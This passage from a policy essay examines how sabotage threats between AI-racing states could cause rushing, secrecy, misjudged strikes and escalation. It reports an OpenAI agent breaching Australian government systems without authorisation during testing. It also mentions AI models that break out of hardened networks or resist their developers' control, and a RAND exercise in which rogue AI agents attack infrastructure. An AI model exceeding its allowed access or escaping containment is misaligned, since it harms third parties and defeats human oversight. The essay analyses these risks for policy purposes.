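In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), participants raced in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved the player one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

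The data didn't support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those who faced 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk didn't predict the choice. But when the researchers looked at how each race unfolded, they found that an opponent's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round. Players who were behind also chose it more often, but this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

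There was no sabotage in the experiment, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks. If the patterns carry over to governments, an attack that put a project behind would make its leaders less careful, and a government that saw its rival hurrying would hurry too. The results also give reason to doubt threats that rely on a heavy penalty, because raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference. But the researchers found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so the patterns still need to be confirmed by a further experiment.

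### From a threat to an accident

A threatened project may simply have less time for testing. In the *Strategic Preemption* model, *τ* months of safety research give an AI a chance of 1 − exp(−*λτ*) of being safe, where *λ* is the speed at which the research makes progress. Suppose a builder regards being overtaken, losing its project and causing a disaster as equally bad, and *h* is its monthly risk of being overtaken or sabotaged. Its best choice is then to stop testing when the chance that the AI is safe reaches

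*λ*/(*λ* + *h*).

If *λ* is 10% a month and the builder faces a 5% monthly risk of being overtaken, it tests for 11 months and accepts a 33% chance of disaster. If a rival adds a 5% monthly risk of sabotage, the builder tests for seven months and accepts a 50% chance of disaster.

The sum is an inference from the model, but other evidence supports it. In most of the race models that let competitors choose how much care to take, they take less when a little speed is worth more, and in the experiment people took more risks when they fell behind. Lost testing time is therefore the best-supported way a threat might lead to an accident, although none of this evidence comes from a project that expected an attack.

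A project that expects sabotage has to treat outside evaluators as possible sources of leaks, so secrecy could keep out the people most likely to notice a fault. There is good evidence that attacks drive programmes into hiding, as happened with Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid on the Osirak reactor. The evidence that hidden programmes have more accidents is weaker. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a fatal anthrax outbreak caused by a laboratory in the Soviet biological weapons programme, which operated in closed cities left off most maps. But less secret laboratories have accidents too, so one outbreak doesn't show that secrecy was the cause.

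The money for hardening a project against sabotage could come out of the budget for AI chips, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, or out of safety research. Suppose safety research gets 10% of a project's budget and hardening costs another 10%. If every department gives up a tenth of its money, safety research still gets 9%. If the leaders protect the chips and engineers and take all the money from safety, safety research stops and the project hardly slows down. A worried government might instead increase the budget, so that neither chips nor safety research would lose money. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish which choice leaders would make.

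If a saboteur alters a project's training data or code and the engineers don't notice, the finished model may behave in ways their tests never covered. If they notice and go back to a clean copy, they have to repeat the safety tests on everything they train from it. Engineers who expect foreign sabotage may also blame it when a training run fails strangely, and overlook the possibility that the model itself is resisting their control.

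Fear of tampering could also improve safety, because a project that inspected every model for sabotage might find dangerous faults that no saboteur had caused. But inspections take extra time, which a threatened project is trying to save. Both possibilities are inferred from how developers train AI, which doesn't show how often either would happen.

### What AI companies did under competition

AI companies have both relaxed and tightened their precautions while competing. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligent AI, after both team leaders left. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats such closures as evidence that competitors are giving up safety for speed. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, citing competitors that might not pause.

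In the same year, several companies said they wanted to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In September he called on companies to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon backed the call. By then more than 1,300 people had signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would need.

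In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto them. In November it announced the delay to its next model, and OpenAI agreed to admit assessors from four outside organisations, though it can ask them to delay publication. These steps are modest, but they show that companies can let outsiders inspect their work while competing intensely.

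Commercial competition is a poor guide to how a project would behave under threat of attack. A company that finishes second still has its models, its customers and another chance next year, but a project destroyed by sabotage may have very little left. Fear of sabotage could therefore cause more haste than fear of a competitor. It should also discourage openness more. A company can reassure its customers and regulators by admitting evaluators, with little risk that a competitor will attack it, but a government whose project is under threat has more to lose by admitting them. A serious threat of sabotage might therefore end the openness of 2026.

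But governments have some advantages over companies. A government can order a pause without frightening away investors, and it can pay for more safety research from taxes. It can also negotiate with the state that threatens it and offer something in return for restraint, whereas companies that agreed to slow down might break competition law. So the record of AI companies could make a threatened government project look either safer or more dangerous than it would be, and that record can't be used to estimate the size of the rushing effect.

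### How a threat could make a project more careful

A project's leaders might take more care if they thought recklessness would provoke an attack. MAIM's supporters make this argument about intelligence recursion, hoping the threat of sabotage will persuade states to avoid it. In the extended race model, a threat of this kind cut the risk from 25% to 7%.

Nuclear weapons provide some evidence that states hold back when they fear the consequences. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that most states that could build nuclear weapons, including Argentina and Brazil, don't risk a race that could bring strong international retaliation. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty they also get help with peaceful nuclear technology, so they gain from being open. But most of them knew they were so far behind the nuclear powers that racing would have been futile. North Korea, which was much more hostile to its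 rivals, went ahead anyway. The comparison is less encouraging for AI because China and the United States are closely matched.

Threats could also leave more time for safety work if they slowed both sides, and *Against racing to AGI* argues that mutual deterrence would do so. Leaders who believed their rival had stopped would have less reason to skip tests. This argument depends on each side being confident about what the other is doing. A state that suspected its rival of continuing in secret would still feel pressure to race, and would also fear sabotage.

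Security against spies can also help to contain an AI, because both require strict limits on who can copy the model, control over what leaves the network and records of what every account does. A project that introduced these measures to keep out foreign spies would also make it harder for its own AI to copy itself elsewhere. This protection is more valuable now that AI models can break into hardened test networks, because such models may also be able to escape from the network they run on. The overlap between the measures is enough to show a benefit without any record of accidents, but the size of the benefit is hard to estimate.

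Other kinds of hardening don't help in this way. Burying a data centre protects it from missiles but does nothing to contain an AI with an internet connection. A project that keeps copies of its model at ten sites in case of an attack has to guard every copy.

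## Whether states can tell when to strike, and what follows if they are wrong

A sabotage threat gives a project's leaders a reason to be careful only if their rival is less likely to attack a careful project than a reckless one. The rival therefore needs to know roughly what is going on inside foreign data centres. It could miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack a harmless project.

Arnold gives an example of each mistake in an August 2025 commentary for AI Frontiers. American spies might notice China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it was advancing rapidly in AI, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington would then sabotage a harmless project, and China might retaliate. Or the spies might overlook a powerful new design for AI models, and China would reach superintelligence before anyone tried to stop it.

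### What a foreign government can see

Chips, data centres and computing power are the easiest parts of an AI project to watch. Arnold doubts they are a reliable guide to progress, because better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than American frontier models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Their failure to foresee it was mild, because R1 was nowhere near superintelligence, but it was the kind of failure Arnold fears. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival crosses it.

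States also have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some spread over several sites, and more in allied European countries. Monitoring is still probably easier for China than for the United States, because security at American laboratories is lax, while Chinese counterintelligence faces fewer legal limits and China's leading AI companies have close ties to the state. Chinese companies publish many of their models, but a published model reveals more about finished work than about a laboratory's current projects.

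If Arnold is right, the United States is more likely than China to misjudge its rival. It also seems to have better models for breaking into networks, so it may be more able than China to attack but less able to tell whether it should. The same models should help it spy, which would make misjudgment less likely. But an intruder who breaks in to check on a project can also steal from it, and the victim can't easily tell which the intruder intended.

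A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to pretend that its projects are behind. Arnold expects such deception to work best when combined with secrecy and counterespionage. But a rival that sees through the deception will probably stop believing true reassurances too.

### How many attacks would hit the wrong project

A state can make one kind of mistake less often by accepting more of the other. Suppose a government watches 100 large foreign AI projects, and five of them are attempts to build superintelligence. The table uses invented percentages to show what might happen if the government attacked on little evidence, on moderate evidence, or only on strong evidence.

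| Evidence required | Dangerous projects attacked | Harmless projects attacked | Share of attacks that hit harmless projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 95% | 40% | 89% |
| Moderate | 80% | 10% | 70% |
| Strong | 50% | 1% | 28% |

Even with moderate evidence, seven in ten attacks are mistakes, because harmless projects are far more common than dangerous ones. That share rises if the threat works. If fear of sabotage reduced the number of dangerous projects from five to one, about 93% of attacks would hit harmless projects.

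The government could check each alarm against an independent source before acting. If that source were as accurate as the first, the share of attacks that are mistaken would fall from 70% to 23%. But the government would miss 36% of the dangerous projects instead of 20%, and the second check might take too long to stop a fast intelligence recursion.

These errors change what the target's leaders do. Suppose they value a finished project at 100 if they hurry and at 60 if they take care, because a careful project takes longer and may come second. If their rival destroys the project, they get nothing. Against a rival that acts on moderate evidence, a reckless project is worth 20 on average and a careful one 54, so they take care. Against a rival that attacks half of all projects, careful or not, a reckless project is worth 50 and a careful one 30, so they hurry, as they would have without the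 threat.

A rival that demands strong evidence before striking spares nearly every careful project, but it also lets half of the reckless ones finish. Care is then worth 59 to a government and recklessness 50, so a slightly more ambitious government would choose recklessness. Demanding strong evidence therefore deters recklessness only weakly.

All this assumes that the target's leaders know how well their rival can tell projects apart. They would have to guess, probably based mostly on what the rival had already attacked. One strike on a cloud computing service could convince them that restraint would not protect them.

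### Acting on a weak alarm

A government may attack even when it thinks the alarm is probably false. In the example, an alarm based on moderate evidence is correct about 30% of the time. A rival's superintelligence would cause the government a loss of 100, and an attack would cause it a loss of 25, mostly through retaliation. An attack that was certain to work would prevent a loss of 30 on average, so the government would attack. If the attack had only a 50% chance of working, it would prevent a loss of 15 on average, and the government would do better to wait.

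The government would also wait if it expected to lose less from the rival's success. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in the collection from Perry World House and RAND that AGI would not end the nuclear standoff. A state that planned to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once could never test the plan properly, and the enemy could use decoys, vary its routines and keep important systems off any network. If these obstacles lowered the expected loss in the example from 100 to 60, even an attack on the rival's AI project that was certain to work would save only 18. Fearon's argument is a reason to worry less about a rival that controls its AI, but not about one that loses control of it.

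Karl Mueller, whose essay is in the same volume, points out that leaders act on what they believe AGI can do, whether or not they are right. Mueller therefore advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate AGI's military value while its rival is nervous. The US government has limited control over such claims, because AI companies have good reasons to make large promises to investors.

Arnold describes how each government's fear could increase the other's. Each knows that its rival will attack if it seems close to superintelligence, so each has a reason to attack first, and each knows that the other is reasoning the same way. Critics at RAND have called the result a hair-trigger balance. Mueller is less worried about large wars, because leaders seldom knowingly take enormous risks and can easily see how destructive a war between great powers would be. Mueller worries more about small attacks,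 which look cheap, safe and easy to hide. Together, these arguments suggest that a sudden missile strike on a data centre is less likely than a gradual increase in covert sabotage, at least at first.

Evidence from a role-playing game suggests that governments might go further. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies, and governments that fall behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers see this as a growing concern. However, the players know that the game is about transformative AI, so they never have to work out whether a rival has such a project at all, which is the question that troubles Arnold.

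Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House and RAND volume, thinks the uncertainty is more dangerous than the technology. Kreps compares the years before AGI to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union misread each other through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten the dangerous period, provided governments could follow each other's progress through published tests and signs such as the use of computing power. On this view, a threat that delays AI by two years also gives governments two more years to misjudge each other.

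Miles Brundage takes nearly the opposite position in the same volume. He argues that speed leads companies to cut corners, and notes that they once held finished models back for months but now often give outside testers only days or weeks. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness as much as speed. A race under threat of sabotage would have little openness, so it could combine the haste Brundage fears with the uncertainty Kreps fears.

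### What monitoring could settle

The obvious remedy is to let states check on each other, but *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the history of arms control to explain why this is difficult. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

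Suppose there had been 20 suspicious tremors a year and one of them was a real test. Inspecting three at random would have given a 15% chance of finding it, and inspecting seven a 35% chance. No seismologist could say which chance was good enough. Daley argues that each government was making a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept.

Daley imagines a modest agreement on AI under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them, but neither country would have to stop anything. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a jointly run technical body would compare them with chip inventories. The table shows what such monitoring could probably establish. Its last row is an inference from Daley's account.

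| What a worried government wants to know | Could the monitors find out? |
|---|---|
| Is a known site carrying out a very large training run? | Probably, from its power use, network and chip records |
| Is the run bigger than the declared size? | Perhaps, but close checks could expose commercial and military secrets |
| Is there a hidden site? | Only with good chip inventories and ordinary spying |
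| Has a developer split one run between companies or countries? | Only if the monitors can add up the parts |
| What can the finished model do? | No, because better algorithms get more out of the same computation |
| Has an intelligence recursion begun? | Probably not, because AI models that do research can look like models that serve customers |

Monitoring would therefore be most useful for ruling out a large secret training run. It would be much less useful for telling a reckless project from a careful one of the same size, which a sabotage threat requires. A model can also gain new abilities without another training run for monitors to detect, if it is given more computation while in use.

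Monitors could also use records of when chips are busy or broken to infer when a laboratory runs its experiments and how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis. Daley warns that better AI would help monitors detect cheating, but would also help them extract secrets from data that looked harmless when a government agreed to share it. Governments would respond by sharing less. That would leave more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement could use it to demand more intrusive checks, which would make the fear of spying worse.

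A sabotage threat would strengthen this cycle by making any leak about a project's weak points more dangerous. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the Perry World House and RAND volume, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so mixed that inspectors can't check one without seeing the other. They propose that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel that would give military AI distinct hardware or safety rules, so that outsiders could recognise it. This might calm fears about weapons, but a recursion could start in a civilian laboratory, where these distinctions would not reveal it.

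The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that arms control works by counting and limiting weapons, which makes little sense for a general-purpose technology such as AI. Daley's proposal partly avoids this objection because it asks only for warning and sets no limit on capability.

Daley hopes to give monitors the answer they need without exposing the secrets around it. A chip might confirm that a run stayed below the limit and reveal nothing else, and the inspected state could audit what the monitors had kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of secret information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that the method would work against a hostile government. Scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring system for the later nuclear test ban. Daley wants much shorter rounds of joint testing that begin before the two governments have fixed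 their negotiating positions.

The checks also have to be quick. If monitors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they are too late to prevent it.

Even good technology would not give both governments a reason to take part. Daley assumes both would gain from avoiding surprises, but admits that a leader who expected a lasting and decisive advantage would refuse to give its rival any warning. This is a serious problem for MAIM because its supporters assume superintelligence would be decisive. The leaders most likely to take sabotage threats seriously may also be the least willing to accept inspections.

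### From a spoiled training run to a war

Suppose China covertly ruins an important American training run and the Americans find out. Their simplest response would be to ruin a Chinese run in return. Mueller doubts that threatening this would deter China, because a state that was losing the race might be happy to sacrifice its own project to ruin the leader's. Washington would therefore need to threaten something China valued more than its AI projects, such as its trade or armed forces.

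China would probably see its original attack as self-defence and the American response as the real escalation. Mueller adds that if the attack damaged AI that the American military used, Washington could see the attack as preparation for war. Neither government would know exactly how much damage would provoke a nuclear response from the other, and each might be unsure of its own threshold.

Quiet attacks reduce this danger because the victim may never be sure whom to blame. But an attack small enough to hide usually achieves less, so the attacker has to repeat it. If each act of sabotage had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a major war, 20 of them would add about two percentage points of war risk. In the earlier example with two rival states, an increase of 1.6 points was enough to cancel the benefit of mutual threats.

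States might also make escalation more likely on purpose. Mueller mentions that a government can make its threats of retaliation more believable by placing valuable sites near civilians, so that an attacker knows a strike would cause outrage. MAIM's supporters want data centres far from cities so that a strike would cause less outrage. A government that rejected MAIM could therefore make the physical steps of the escalation ladder much more dangerous by building its data centres near cities.

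Attacks on data centres during the 2026 Iran war show what physical strikes can do, although they resulted from the war rather than causing it. More than six months after Iranian drones hit its sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, Amazon said it could not restart several of them, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that Iran also claimed in July to have destroyed that hub with cruise missiles. Iran's claim about its own success is weak evidence, but the lasting damage from the drones is well established.

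Amazon told its customers to move their data to other regions, so the attack did more lasting harm to the sites than to the work they hosted. It also discouraged investment. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the large Abu Dhabi data-centre complex where it was supposed to be the first tenant. The Emirates are now considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. If they build them, attackers will have fewer options short of very heavy weapons, much as happened with Iran's nuclear sites.

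The damage to Amazon's sites apparently did not widen the war, but fighting was already under way, and the Emirates and Bahrain have no nuclear weapons. Their mild response does not mean that China or the United States would respond as mildly to a peacetime strike at home.

### Accidents that look like attacks

An AI system can also break into a foreign network without orders from anyone. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise about this that RAND ran four times in 2025, with 50 participants in all, including 17 current or former government officials. The participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible.

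The players' choices depended on whom they blamed for the attack. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks before the AI spread. They saw little chance of doing both. They favoured more aggressive responses because they were unsure whether more attacks were coming.

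A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack. By then, a government that had mobilised against China would have alienated the partner it most needed. The exercise shows that experienced officials would want to respond before they knew who was responsible, but it can't show how likely such a mistake is, because its designers wrote both the attack and the lack of evidence into the story. The players also found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

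A much milder version of this happened on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a portal run by Services Australia, the agency that handles the country's public health insurance. The agent was researching public spending on medicines during an internal exercise, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) reported that it did not reach anyone's medical records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called the breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

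OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian authorities in September, through a general email address, according to Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that its models had entered government sites without authorisation during training and evaluation, and apologised for its response. A few days later it disclosed a breach of another Australian agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

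For sabotage threats, the delay matters more than the breach. OpenAI did not know what its agent had done for about two months. If Australian officials had spotted the intruder in July and asked Washington for an explanation, nobody there could have given the true one. Australia is an American ally and had no reason to expect an attack. If the agent had entered a Chinese AI laboratory instead, Beijing would have seen an American system breaking into the kind of place that Americans were publicly discussing as a target.

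Accidents like this also give saboteurs an excuse. Before 2026, a government whose AI broke into a rival's data centre would have struggled to convince anyone that the AI had done so by accident during a test. Now there is a real example, so a rival may have to take that explanation seriously even when it is false.

An attack that passes for an accident causes less trouble at first, because the victim has nobody to retaliate against. But if the victim discovers a year later that a dozen puzzling failures were sabotage, it would have to respond to a long campaign all at once, perhaps during a crisis over something else.

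### What agreed rules could prevent

In their September 2025 defence of MAIM in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Khoja respond to much of this by arguing that the right stabilising measures can turn the impulse to sabotage into deterrence. Besides the escalation ladder and inspections, the original paper asked states to distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones, so that they would not attack data centres that merely serve consumers.

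These measures address the right problems. The table shows how many of them existed in late 2026, as far as is publicly known.

| Measure | Mistake it could prevent | Needs the rival's cooperation? | In place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better intelligence on foreign projects | Missing a dangerous project or attacking a harmless one | No | Partly |
| Tracing cyberattacks to their source | Retaliating against the wrong state | No | Partly |
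| A channel for reporting incidents | Taking an accident for an attack | Yes | Announced in September 2026 |
| An agreed escalation ladder | Taking limited sabotage for the start of a war | Yes | No |
| Inspections of AI projects | Attacking a harmless project | Yes | No |

The measures that need no cooperation help, but they are not enough. Better intelligence helps a government make fewer mistakes of both kinds, yet Arnold doubts that either country can distinguish dangerous projects accurately and quickly enough. Arnold also objects that the paper relies on AI-assisted inspection once projects become smaller and more scattered. The tools for this do not exist yet, and they may not be ready before a project passes the point at which inspectors were supposed to catch it.

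The attacker's anonymity, which MAIM's supporters count as a strength, also makes it easier to blame an innocent state for an accident. Mueller considers the ability to trace attacks clearly desirable, but it would weaken MAIM by reducing that anonymity. If states agreed to take responsibility for any sabotage they carried out, there would be less confusion, though the attacker would have to accept open retaliation.

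So the advocates' reply is strong if Washington and Beijing have already agreed on rules, but much weaker today. Until inspections began, each government would have to act on what its spies could learn. An early mistake might also prevent a later agreement, because few governments would admit inspectors from a state that had just sabotaged a harmless project.

The incident channel is the measure closest to being useful. One government could use it to tell the other quickly that an AI had escaped its instructions and that nobody had ordered an attack. But a government can only report what it knows, and in the Australian case the company took two months to notice the breach and longer to report it. The channel would be much more valuable if AI companies had to search for such breaches and report them within days. Each government could adopt that rule without waiting for the other.
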